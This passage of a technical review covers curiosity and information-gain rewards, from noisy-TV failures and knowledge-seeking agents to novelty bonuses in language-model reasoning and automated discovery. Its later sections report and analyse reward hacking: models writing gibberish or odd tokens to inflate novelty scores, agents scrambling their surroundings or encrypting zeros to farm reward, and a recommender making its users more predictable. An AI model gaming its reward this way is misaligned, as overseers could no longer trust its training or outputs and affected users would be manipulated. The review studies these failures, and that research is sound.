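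The researchers then made the leftmost state of the chain random, so that any action there was equally likely to leave the agent in place or move it one step to the right. MAX still explored the chain, but more slowly. The researchers attribute this to the models having seen different random outcomes for the same input, which made them disagree about the probabilities. This spurious disagreement, right beside the starting point, outweighed the weaker signal from unexplored states far to the right. In theory, the formula separates the two kinds of uncertainty, but three small networks trained on limited data did so only roughly.

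For continuous movements, Shyam and colleagues reduced the influence of the models' noise estimates because they converge at different speeds. The variance in their formula gave 90% of the weight to a fixed upper limit and 10% to the model's own estimate, so the calculation was close to one that assumes equal noise everywhere. The method still worked well with a small amount of noise added to the state. In a U-shaped maze, a simulated four-legged robot reached the far end within 12,000 steps, by which time the reactive methods were about halfway.

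An agent has less to learn from seeing something a second time, but MAX calculates the value of a plan as if its models stayed the same throughout. In the chain, the agent therefore planned to loop between pairs of uncertain states, counting the same information repeatedly, when visiting many different states would have been better.

Sekar and colleagues' agent, Plan2Explore, applies the idea to camera images. It learns a compact model of its world, and five small networks predict the features of the next image. The agent practises inside the learned model, where it receives a reward for reaching imagined situations in which the five predictions differ. After exploring without any task, it learns a task from the model alone. On a range of simulated robot tasks, it performed nearly as well as an agent that had received the task's reward throughout training. It could also use its model to run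 backward and do flips, which an agent trained only to run forward could not do.

These tests show that disagreement leads an agent to collect broadly useful data, but they included no noisy TV. Sekar and colleagues derive disagreement as an approximation to information gain by assuming that every prediction has the same fixed variance. The noise term is then constant, so it doesn't affect the comparison between actions. They point out that the method can still be used where the amount of noise varies, since it then measures what the agent learns about the average outcome. But as the two screens show, it measures this in units that favour the noisier screen.

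### Agents that seek only knowledge

Theorists have studied what such rewards would do without these approximations. Knowledge-seeking agents are idealized Bayesian agents with no task except to learn about their world. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set out three versions in a common notation. Each agent has a set of hypotheses ν about its environment, with a weight $w_\nu$ for how strongly it believes each one. Its prediction for a percept $e$, meaning everything it perceives in one step, is the weighted average

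$$\xi(e)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e)$$

After each percept, the agent multiplies every weight by $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$, which raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted the percept well.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced the first knowledge-seeking agent, which receives a reward for improbable percepts. Its goal is to explore its world completely, and Orseau proved that it does so optimally in the long run, under certain conditions on how far ahead it plans. The reward is the surprisal, $-\log\xi(e)$, in one version and $-\xi(e)$ in another.

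In a world without randomness, surprisal accurately measures learning. Suppose eight hypotheses are equally likely, and four predict that a lamp will be on and four that it will be off. Either observation has a surprisal of 1 bit and rules out four hypotheses, which reduces the entropy of the weights from 3 bits to 2. A deterministic hypothesis leaves no entropy in the observation, so the second term of the mutual information formula is zero and expected surprisal equals expected information gain.

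In a random environment, observations can have high surprisal without providing any information gain. If all eight hypotheses agree that a television picks one of eight channels at random, each press gives 3 bits of surprisal but leaves the hypotheses' weights unchanged. Orseau acknowledged this problem in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he said that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments and might otherwise "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

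The repaired version, called KL-KSA, receives a reward equal to the reduction in the entropy of its weights. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, show that it doesn't treat noise as information, even when its hypotheses include every random environment that a computer program could describe. They also show that it avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, which makes sense for an agent that values future learning because a trap may cut it off from everything it has yet to see.

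The reduction in an agent's entropy and the divergence between its new and old beliefs are equal only on average. Suppose an agent gives hypothesis A a probability of 90% and B 10%, then makes an observation that had a 10% chance under A and a 90% chance under B. Its beliefs move to 50% each. They diverge from the old ones by 0.74 bits, but the agent is now less certain, so KL-KSA receives a reward of −0.53 bits. If the agent sees the opposite result, its entropy falls by 0.37 bits, although its beliefs diverge from the old ones by only 0.10 bits. Weighted by the probability of each result, both measures average 0.21 bits, so an agent that maximizes expected reward makes the same choice with either.

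Aslanides and colleagues compared the three agents in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward with 75% probability whenever the agent stood on it. The agents' objectives did not include this reward, but its randomness made the dispenser a kind of noisy TV. In the first set of runs, only the dispenser's location was unknown. That left at most 100 hypotheses, or about 6.6 bits to learn, and nothing more to learn once an agent had found the dispenser.

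The surprisal-seeking agent then stayed at the dispenser, where each unpredictable payout earned it another 0.81 bits on average. At that rate, nine steps yield more than the whole search for the dispenser could. The agent that earned $-\xi(e)$ stayed too. KL-KSA had no reason to prefer any tile, so it wandered at random and explored slightly more of the maze. In a second set of runs, the agents also had to learn the layout of the walls and the payout probability of each tile. KL-KSA now explored far more than the other two. In one run, it found the dispenser within 36 steps, moved on, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440.

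The agent also kept returning to tiles it had already visited. In the second set of runs, it treated each tile's payout probability as a separate unknown with a uniform prior, so every visit provided more information about that probability. A tile that has paid nothing ten times in a row still yields about 0.05 bits on the next visit. This behavior followed from the agent's model, although a person would probably have concluded much sooner that an ordinary floor tile never pays out.

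### Where the guarantee weakens

The prior determines how long noise looks informative. In one example, a screen has 84 by 84 pixels, each black or white at random, and the agent's model treats each pixel as a separate coin with an unknown bias. If every pixel has been black half the time, then after a hundred frames the next frame yields about 0.007 bits per pixel, or about 50 bits for the whole screen. After a thousand frames, each new frame still yields about 5 bits, whereas a door that leads to one of two equally likely rooms yields only 1 bit. An agent rewarded for the exact information gain would therefore stay at the screen for thousands of frames. If its model assumed one shared bias for all the pixels, it would leave almost immediately.

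Hou and colleagues made a similar criticism in 2025. They accept that agents rewarded for reducing uncertainty eventually escape a noisy TV, but argue that this takes so much data that noise dominates early exploration. They contend that most methods need either strong prior assumptions about the environment or massive amounts of experience to filter out noise.

The theory also assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, with equal probability, but the coin is actually fair. The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, so by its own calculation it can expect to learn at most 1 bit in total. Each head shifts the odds toward 70% and each tail shifts them back by the same factor, so the agent's belief drifts at random without settling. Whenever the two hypotheses are close to even again, the agent expects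 to gain about 0.12 bits from the next flip. Over 10,000 flips, these expected gains add up to about 45 bits, compared with about 6 bits for an agent with a uniform prior over all possible biases. The agent with only two hypotheses gets more reward because neither is true.

An agent whose hypotheses are all deterministic makes an extreme version of this mistake. As long as it has patterns left, each random flip seems to rule out half of them, so its information gain is a full bit per flip and it behaves exactly like an agent rewarded for surprisal.

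A changing world can also provide endless information. If the brightness of a screen's frames varies around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 5, the information gained from each frame shrinks towards zero. If the average itself wanders at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, the agent's knowledge keeps going out of date, and the gain levels off at about 0.014 bits per frame. If the average wanders ten times as fast, the gain levels off at about ten times that amount. This is real information about the screen's current state, and checking again makes sense if the agent needs to know that state. But a reward for information gain draws the agent to whatever changes quickly, even if the changes have no bearing on anything else.

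In practice, the approximations are probably the most immediate problem. Mavor-Parker and colleagues called estimating epistemic uncertainty from high-dimensional data, such as images, an unsolved problem. In their 2022 tests, an ensemble did badly when an action filled the screen with uniformly random pixels. One likely reason is that each frame of static is a new input, as it is for random network distillation, so the ensemble's models can make different predictions even if each has learned that static is always followed by more static.

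Ensembles can also give too little reward for data the agent could learn from. Jarrett and colleagues note that large ensembles are hard to train and that their members often converge too early on the same outputs. If five networks make the same wrong prediction, their disagreement is zero, and the agent gets no intrinsic reward for collecting the data that would correct them.

Even so, disagreement has held up better than most alternatives in recent tests with action-triggered noise, including the grid mazes of Joseph and colleagues and the MountainCar test of Hou and colleagues.

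Even a perfect estimate of information gain would not measure whether the information matters. Suppose the walls of a maze carry random patterns of black and white squares that never change. The first look at a panel of 200 squares yields 200 bits, because the agent can remember the pattern and predict it correctly on the next visit. Finding out which of two corridors leads to the exit yields 1 bit. An agent rewarded only for information gain would ignore static on a television, but it would still study the patterns on the walls.

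## Curiosity rewards in language models and automated discovery

Language models learn to solve mathematical problems partly through reinforcement learning, and since 2025 several research groups have added curiosity bonuses to this training. The model writes its solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that this makes the environment fully deterministic. The next state is the existing text plus the chosen token, so all the randomness comes from the model's own sampling.

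When a language model writes, the next state is just the current text plus the chosen token, so a forward model that knows the token could predict that state perfectly. Curiosity rewards for text therefore have to measure something other than prediction error for the next state, usually how improbable or unfamiliar the text is. A language model can produce something like static at any moment by writing improbable words, whereas an agent in a maze has to find a television or carry one.

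If the reward is the average surprisal of the model's own tokens, the divergence between the model and the true distribution is always zero, because the same model chooses the tokens and assigns their probabilities. The expected reward is then just the entropy of the model's choices, which is highest when every token is equally likely. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the maximum is about 17 bits per token, and the text that reaches it is gibberish. Yang and colleagues warn that a model can inflate token-level novelty scores by writing incoherent text.

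### Perplexity as curiosity

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration), based a bonus on surprisal but limited it in several ways. The model trains on mathematics problems, and a program rewards it according to whether the final answer is correct. The researchers first tried visit counts, which required grouping similar solutions. Most solutions landed in the same few groups, so the counts hardly distinguished between them.

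CDE instead uses the average surprisal of an answer $o$ with $T$ tokens to a question $q$, which is the logarithm of its perplexity:

$$B(q,o) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

The total reward is

$$\tilde r = r + \omega\,\min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward for correctness, α scales the bonus, κ caps it and ω is a weight that falls during training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω = 1 and κ = 2 (invented values). A correct answer then earns at most 1.5, and a wrong answer at best −0.5, however strange it is. Once the bonus reaches the cap, stranger text earns nothing more. Dai and colleagues also prove that the bonus favours unusual solutions among the correct answers and discourages confident mistakes most strongly among the wrong ones.

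The cap does not rule out empty novelty. A program that checks only the final answer won't notice odd wording before it, so a correct solution padded with rare words could earn the full bonus. The training algorithm can also magnify small bonuses. GRPO, one of the two algorithms in the study, samples a group of answers to each question and computes an advantage for each, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

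$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If only one of five answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 2. If all five are correct and one has a slightly larger bonus than the others, that answer also gets an advantage of 2, because the algorithm divides by the spread, however small.

CDE's second bonus is for PPO, which trains a critic to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished answer. The critic gets several output heads, each trained on a different random sample of answers, and the bonus is the standard deviation of their predictions, with a similar cap. The bonus thus measures ensemble disagreement about future reward instead of future observations. It should resist gibberish better than perplexity, since the heads can all learn that gibberish leads to wrong answers. In training, the average disagreement fell steadily and was higher on problems from outside the training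 set.

The experiments used a model with about 4 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics problems. The perplexity bonus raised GRPO's average accuracy from 48.2% to 50.6%. Sixteen critic heads raised PPO's average from 46.5% to 48.6%, while two heads made almost no difference. On both the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition exam, the perplexity bonus raised accuracy from about 21 to 23.5%. Each year has 30 problems, so the gain is less than one problem per attempt, and the results tables do not show how much separate training runs vary.

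The bonus raised average accuracy only when its weight was reduced during training. With a constant weight, accuracy was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus, and the entropy of the model's choices kept fluctuating. Gradual reductions gave 48.7% and 49.7%. Keeping the bonus strong early in training and then cutting it abruptly gave the best result, 50.6%. Dai and colleagues mention that an unlimited bonus could lead to strange but poor answers, but they don't report a run in which the model learned to write them.

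### Random network distillation for whole answers

*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces i-MENTOR, which adapts random network distillation to reasoning. Rewarding every token separately would favour long answers. For example, five answers to one question, between 253 and 701 tokens long, produce 2,434 partial texts, one ending at each token, most of them short. The predictor would therefore train mostly on short texts and make larger errors on long ones, which would earn them larger bonuses. i-MENTOR avoids this by giving the networks the whole question and answer at once.

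If $e$ is the predictor's squared error, a wrong answer earns

$$R = \alpha\cdot\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+n}\cdot\frac{e-e_{\min}}{e_{\max}-e_{\min}}$$

and a correct one earns no bonus. The minimum and maximum come from the current training batch, $n$ is the number of training steps so far, and γ is unrelated to the discount factor. With the paper's settings, α = 0.5 and γ = 40, the largest possible bonus falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.25 at step 40 and about 0.07 at step 250.

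In i-MENTOR, Gao and colleagues give the bonus only to wrong answers because they want more exploration on problems the model cannot yet solve. They add it after computing the advantages, so that it cannot turn a correct answer's positive advantage negative. If one answer in a group of five is correct, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5. The bonus initially raises the advantage of the most unfamiliar wrong answer in the batch to zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages that answer. If all five are wrong and have the same task reward, their advantages are zero and only the bonus guides training on that question, so i-MENTOR could directly reward gibberish.

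The scaling also keeps the bonus from fading as the predictor learns. The least familiar wrong answer in a batch can receive the full bonus even if the predictor's errors are tiny. VIME's division by a recent median had a similar effect. In i-MENTOR, the bonus fades only because the formula reduces it at every step.

Accuracy improved most on Countdown-4, in which the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. It rose from 38.7% to 47.4% with GRPO, averaged over five runs with a spread of about 5 points, and from 33.1% to 38.1% with PPO. On an easier version with three or four numbers, the novelty bonus alone raised GRPO's accuracy from 67.1% to 69.4%. Restricting the bonus to wrong answers and adding it later raised accuracy to 71.3%.

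Gao and colleagues also report that the answers became more varied. However, they measured variety by how slowly the predictor's error fell, which is closely tied to what the bonus rewards. Gibberish would score well on the same measure, so the gains in accuracy are better evidence that the exploration was useful.

### Which answers should earn the bonus

*ExTra* (2026) rewards novelty only in correct answers. It compares a numerical summary of each correct answer with those stored for the same question, and the bonus is one minus the highest similarity. Restricting the bonus to correct answers removes the incentive to write strange wrong ones, but the bonus doesn't help with a question until the model has found a correct answer by other means.

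*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also rewards only correct answers, but measures surprisal with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, which keeps the standard of novelty from drifting during training. The score is the average of the 100 largest token surprisals in an answer. The method compares this score with the scores of other correct answers to the same question and limits how far it can deviate from their average. A long, otherwise ordinary solution could still earn a high score if it contained 100 unusual tokens.

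There is some direct evidence that models exploit rewards for variety. *GenBreak* (2025) reports that a model trained partly to produce diverse text sometimes overused punctuation after long training, and that a network meant to detect gibberish did not reliably catch this. But odd text can also appear without any novelty reward, so it does not by itself prove that a curiosity bonus caused it. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models trained on their own judgments of their stories inserted strings of non-English tokens.

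When Yang and colleagues surveyed the main curiosity bonuses for language models in June 2026, nobody had compared them on a shared benchmark, so it is hard to say which safeguards work best, or whether a bonus for wrong answers is better than one for correct answers.

### Searching for surprising hypotheses

Automated discovery systems use a similar reward to choose scientific questions. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name, originally called AutoDS, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The system explores a dataset without a research question from the user. It rewards Bayesian surprise, the divergence between beliefs after and before seeing evidence. The reward guides the search but does not train the language model.

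For each hypothesis, the original system works as follows:

1. A language model proposes an experiment on the dataset and a hypothesis that predicts its outcome.
2. The system asks GPT-4o $n = 30$ times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it any results. Let $k$ be the number of "true" answers.
3. Other copies of the model write Python code for the experiment, interpret the output and review the work.
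4. The system asks 30 more times, now with the results in the prompt. Let $m$ be the number of "true" answers.

The system treats the answers like coin flips, starting from a uniform prior. The average belief before and after the experiment is then

$$\mu_{\text{before}} = \frac{1+k}{2+n}, \qquad \mu_{\text{after}} = \frac{1+k+m}{2+2n}$$

The search receives a reward of 1 if the average belief reaches or crosses 0.5, and 0 otherwise. For example, 6 "true" answers before the experiment and 27 after it move the average belief from 0.22 to 0.55, so the reward is 1. If only 18 of the later answers are "true", the average belief rises to 0.40 and the reward is 0.

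To choose where to look next, the system arranges hypotheses in a tree and gives each one a score:

$$\frac{\text{surprises in its branch}}{N} + C\sqrt{\frac{2\log N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

$N$ is the number of visits to the branch, and $C$ controls how strongly the search favours less-visited branches. With $C = 1$ and 24 visits to the parent, a branch with 6 surprises in 20 visits scores 0.86 and one with 1 surprise in 4 visits scores 1.51, so the search selects the second branch. The language model then writes a new hypothesis based on the earlier experiments along that branch.

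In tests on 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses per dataset, this search found 5% to 29% more surprises than the alternatives and did best on 17 of the datasets. These results were surprising to GPT-4o, so Agarwal and colleagues also asked people whether they found them surprising.

### Whether people were surprised

Three people with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field rated each hypothesis. The 1,620 hypotheses came from searches on four datasets with four different rewards. One was Bayesian surprise, and the others came from asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. The average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

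| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model's rating of surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model's rating of interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model's rating of usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring a change in belief was clearly better at finding surprising results than asking the model what was surprising. But the hypotheses found this way were no more interesting or useful to people than the others. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. Another possibility is that surprise adds little to the value of a hypothesis.

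The paper calls the raters domain experts, though they came from an online recruitment platform and some said they knew little about the dataset's subject. Surprise ratings were similar at every level of familiarity, between 0.62 and 0.66. As the paper describes the survey, participants gave their belief in each hypothesis only once. The study therefore seems to compare the findings with what people expected, without measuring how much the evidence changed their minds.

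Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) gives an example from breast cancer data, in which TP53 gene mutations were less common than chance would predict among patients with PIK3CA gene mutations. The system's average belief in this pattern rose from 0.50 to 0.82, and the oncologists who worked with Ai2 found the result striking. The starting value of 0.50 reflects the model's uncertainty and does not show that the pattern was new to science. Ai2 also reports that a peer-reviewed paper included several of the system's social science findings after independent verification.

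### Surprise from poor beliefs and faulty analyses

Chance variation in the model's answers could trigger the original reward. Suppose an experiment has no effect on GPT-4o, which answers "true" half the time both before and after it. The average belief will still reach or cross 0.5 by chance, and earn the reward, about 35% of the time. Hypotheses that split the model's answers evenly could therefore act as a noisy TV. The 35% figure is calculated from the formula, and no one has reported this failure.

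The researchers found a related fault in how they measured beliefs. In changes dated February 2026, they explain that yes-or-no answers exaggerate moderate beliefs. A model that is 75% confident should choose "true" more than 75% of the time, because it has no way to express doubt. The revised system offers five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and an option not to comment. Its reward also grows with the size of the change in the average belief, so a tiny shift across 0.5 no longer brings the same reward as a complete reversal.

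Combining beliefs with evidence is also difficult. GPT-4o initially gave a belief of 0.96 that health strongly predicts lifespan. After it read 25 statements for and 25 against, its answers averaged 0.51, as if the earlier belief had no influence. The system's formula combines the two sets of answers and gives 0.74. But it counts 30 answers as 30 observations, although they all come from one model reading one set of results. The size of the dataset affects the reward only through those answers.

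A faulty analysis can create a false surprise by contradicting a correct expectation. Suppose the model's expectations are right for 450 of 500 hypotheses, and 2% of the analyses reach the wrong conclusion. The search then finds 49 real surprises and 9 false ones, so about 16% of its apparent discoveries are errors. If the errors share a cause, such as a mislabelled column, the search could keep returning to the branch where they occur.

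Agarwal and colleagues checked 175 experiments on one dataset and judged about 98% of both the plans and their implementations valid. The reviewers were authors of the paper and received only the plan, the analysis and a review summary, so this is weaker evidence than an independent check of the code and statistics would be. Agarwal and colleagues also report that language models sometimes introduced attributes the dataset did not support, despite instructions not to, and warn that this could produce false findings.

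### Old findings that still earn rewards

In a follow-up study, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) report a failure that occurred in practice. AutoDiscovery measured every initial belief without giving the model the earlier findings, so a hypothesis that followed from a previous discovery could count as a new surprise. An agent rewarded for learning progress has a similar problem if it can forget a room and earn the reward for learning it again.

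To measure the effect, the researchers showed GPT-5-mini the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its initial belief. The average number of surprises among 200 hypotheses fell from 85.1 to 53.3, a net drop of about 37%. Showing these findings removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number.

Experts judged that earlier findings were already informative about 13 of 44 supposedly surprising hypotheses in neuroscience (30%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%). These shares are lower than the model-based estimate, though the samples are small.

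Correcting the reward to use the updated beliefs did not, on its own, lead searches to find more genuinely new surprises. By the model's standard, they found almost exactly as many as with the old reward. The system was still choosing at random among the hypotheses it had already written for a branch. The researchers therefore made the search skip hypotheses if earlier findings already shift the model's belief by more than 0.2, and favour those least similar to what it has tested. Together, the changes to the reward and the search increased the number of new surprises by about 31% on average across five subjects.

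*Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) searches for neural networks that recognize images, and it also uses a memory of earlier hypotheses to choose which design to develop further and which uncertain explanation to test next.

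## Information objectives when the agent can shape what it observes

An agent that could calculate its information gain exactly would not be misled by static or a badly trained model. It might still spend its time on self-generated novelty, because its own actions can affect how much there is to learn.

### Shuffling a deck of cards

A deck of 52 cards can lie in 52! different orders. If all of them are equally likely, finding out the order yields

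$$\log_2(52!) \approx 226 \text{ bits}$$

An agent that looks through a shuffled deck gains 226 bits of information about the order of the cards. Looking again yields nothing new unless the agent reshuffles first, and each reshuffle lets it gain another 226 bits. Once the agent knows that a thorough shuffle makes every order equally likely, it learns nothing more about how shuffling works by repeating this.

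Let θ stand for the fixed laws of the agent's world and $s$ for its hidden state, such as the present order of the cards. The expected information from an observation $x$ then has two parts:

$$I(x;\theta,s) = I(x;\theta) + I(x;s\mid\theta)$$

The first part, information about the unknown law, comes in smaller and smaller amounts as the agent observes more. If the deck comes from one of eight shuffling machines with different biases, identifying the machine yields at most 3 bits, however many decks the agent examines. If the unknown law is a continuous quantity, such as the bias of a coin, the total can keep growing, but each observation adds less and less. The second part, information about hidden states, need not shrink this way, because each shuffle restores the uncertainty that the last look removed. Looking through the deck after each of a thousand shuffles yields about 226,000 bits.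 An agent can therefore keep generating information about hidden states as long as it can scramble them.

How much information an agent can gain by scrambling something and then looking at it depends on the scrambling. If the agent riffle shuffles a deck once from a known order, it only needs to learn which half each card came from, so looking at the deck gives it at most 52 bits.

Rewarding information about hidden states can make the agent attracted to a noisy TV again, depending on how the agent's model describes the television. Suppose the television chooses its next channel at random one step early and keeps the choice in memory. The choice is then a hidden state, and the next picture reveals it. If the television instead makes the choice when it shows the picture, there is no hidden state to learn about, even though the viewer sees the same thing. Information about the cards may seem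 more genuine than information about static because the deck has a definite order before the agent looks, but the stored channel is also fixed before the agent looks.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, note that researchers have measured information gain both over fixed hypotheses and over latent variables, quantities the agent can't observe directly. Rewarding only information gain over fixed hypotheses would end the shuffling, but it would also remove the reward for a lot of useful exploration. In a maze with a new layout every episode, the exit's location is a latent variable, and an agent that already understood how such mazes work would have no reason to look for it.

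### Planning to be surprised

Whether the agent shuffles also depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it knows the order of the deck and can do one of three things at each step: shuffle the cards face down, look through them, or open a new drawer to see whether the coin inside shows heads or tails. An agent that values only the next observation will open a drawer, which yields 1 bit, because neither shuffling nor looking through a known deck gives it any information. An agent that values the total information from the next two steps will shuffle, because shuffling and then looking yields 226 bits, while opening two drawers yields 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, alternating between shuffling and looking forever yields a discounted total of about 11,200 bits, compared with 100 bits for opening drawers forever.

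The one-step agent isn't completely safe. If the drawers run out, it has no preference between shuffling and doing nothing, so it may shuffle by accident and then look. But it won't shuffle in order to look. (The channel-changing agents described earlier needed no such plan, because a single press brought an immediate reward.)

Limited planning ability does little to keep an agent from generating its own novelty. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that the computation needed to find an optimal exploration policy grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. With three actions, there are about 3.5 billion possible 20-step sequences but only nine two-step sequences, including shuffling and then looking.

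A designer might therefore want an agent that really does value only the next step, and the obvious way to get one is to set the discount factor to zero. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that this does not always work. Their term "auto-induced distributional shift" means a change in a learner's input data that the learner's own behaviour causes. In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

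| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −1/2 |

Defecting always raises the agent's current reward by half a point and lowers its next reward by a full point. An agent that maximises only its current reward should defect, and agents trained with a simple learning algorithm did. Population-based training trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. When it was added, agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each one still trained with a discount factor of zero. Agents were selected on their results over a longer period, which favoured those whose earlier moves had set up a good reward.

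Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also failed in three of five runs, so selection was not the only cause. In those runs, the agent cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between the agent's successive actions. Because its policy changes slowly, the agent mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −1/2. As a result, the estimated values of cooperation and defection are about equal.

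As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the agents between copies of the environment at every step, so that a different agent benefited from each investment. In the card example, one agent would shuffle and another would look. This "context swapping" reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level, though cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten agents and selection at every step.

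### Making the world predictable

Another possible fix is to subtract any increase in the agent's uncertainty from its reward. Shuffling the deck would subtract 226 bits and looking at the cards would add them back, so the agent would gain nothing by repeating the cycle. But if other people kept shuffling the deck, each shuffle would also subtract 226 bits, and the agent would do better by taking the cards away from them. More generally, this reward favours a world in which little changes.

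Krueger and colleagues demonstrate a similar incentive in learners that only make predictions. In their simplest test, the learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. Guessing more than 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in that round, but it reduces later error by making the other number less variable in the next round. Ordinary training almost never produced this strategy, while population-based training with large populations often did.

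They also simulated a news service that learns to predict which articles people will click. In the simulation, showing people an article increases their interest in its topic, and people who dislike what they see use the service less. The system can therefore become more accurate by predicting better or by ending up with more predictable users. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the system accurate sooner, but it also made people's interests and the mix of users change faster. At equal accuracy, the extra change appeared only in systems that were right more than 60% of the time, perhaps because less accurate ones could not exploit their effect on users. Context swapping did not work well here.

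The researchers built these effects on users into the simulation, so we can't use it to estimate how much real news services change their readers. It does show that a different training procedure can increase the effect on users even when the objective stays the same. A curiosity reward does the opposite, encouraging the learner to seek observations that are harder to predict, but it has the same weakness if the learner can influence the data that determine its score.

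### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress treats the creation of new observations as a good thing, provided they contain something to learn. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, the agent stores everything it has ever observed and keeps looking for a shorter program that reproduces this history. If $C(p,h)$ is the length in bits of program $p$ for history $h$, the reward for replacing an old program with a new one is

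$$r^i = C(p_{\text{old}},h) - C(p_{\text{new}},h)$$

Both programs have to reproduce the same history, so the agent can't gain by switching to easier data or by forgetting. But each evaluation covers the agent's whole life so far, and Schmidhuber listed measures of progress that need less computation as future work.

His standard example is gravity. Newton's law takes only a few symbols to write but shortens the description of a vast number of observations of falling objects, and Einstein's theory shortens it further by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions. Like other rewards for learning progress, this one leads the agent to lose interest in noise and in what it has already mastered. The agent also loses interest in patterns that would take too much effort to compress.

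On this account, the purpose of scientists and artists is to generate novelty in the form of data with new regularities. Physicists invent experiments to produce data that follow previously unknown laws. Artists combine familiar things so that the whole has a shorter description than the separate parts. Both are rewarded when they or their audience discover how to compress the data.

The theory handles the card example well. A simple program might store each card in 6 bits, or 312 bits per deck. When the agent notices that no card appears twice, it can reduce this to 226 bits. After that, the old and new programs need the same number of bits for every further deck, so the agent gets no further reward for shuffling.

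The reward for the discovery depends on how many decks the agent has already stored. With one deck in its history, the agent saves 86 bits minus the length of the new rule, while with a thousand decks it saves about 86,000 bits. An agent that could control the timing would therefore earn more reward by collecting compressible data first and finding the pattern later.

### Encrypting zeros

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, described an extreme case of an agent shaping what it observes to earn reward. He raised it after a talk by Schmidhuber at the 2009 Singularity Summit and later used it in *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011) to argue against simple goals for AI. He argued that an agent rewarded for compression progress need not do science or make art. It could build a device that generates a secret key, encrypts a long string of zeros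 with it, shows the agent the result and then reveals the key.

Suppose the string is a million bits long and the key has 256 bits. The encrypted string looks random without the key, so the agent has to store all of it. Once the agent has the key, a short program can regenerate the string by encrypting a million zeros. The agent saves more than 999,000 bits and can start again with a new key.

A better source of reward than this device would be hard to find, because an agent can't save more bits than its sensors have taken in, and the device lets it save nearly all of them. A real scientific discovery usually saves a smaller share, because it leaves a lot of measurement noise that no law can compress. A device that produced only zeros would not work, because the agent would compress them immediately.

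In 2010, Looks, in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, examined a version by Steve Rayhawk in which a pseudo-random number generator takes the place of encryption. A secret seed of $n$ bits produces a sequence of $2^n$ bits, which a limited learner can't tell from noise until it sees the seed. Looks found that the size of the reward depends on how the agent accounts for computing time:

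- **Computing time is free.** The agent can describe the sequence by its first few bits and a program that tries every seed until one fits. Learning the seed gains it almost nothing.
- **Doubling the computing time costs one bit.** Schmidhuber suggested this as an alternative measure. Trying all the seeds takes roughly $n\,2^n$ steps, which adds about $n + \log_2 n$ bits to the cost. Generating the sequence from the known seed already adds about $n$, so learning the seed saves only about $\log_2 n$ bits.
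- **The agent can't try all the seeds.** It must store the full sequence until it learns the seed, and then it saves nearly everything.

With a 40-bit seed, the sequence is about 1.1 trillion bits long. The second kind of agent gains about 5 bits from learning the seed, while the third gains about 1.1 trillion. Looks notes that the third case is the one that matters, because Schmidhuber meant his principle for agents with limited computing power.

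To benefit from the device, a learner must be unable to find the key by itself but able to use it once it is shown. The small networks in most of the game experiments would probably fail to decrypt anything even with the key in view, so the device's output would be no different from static to them. A system that can write and run programs could use the key without difficulty.

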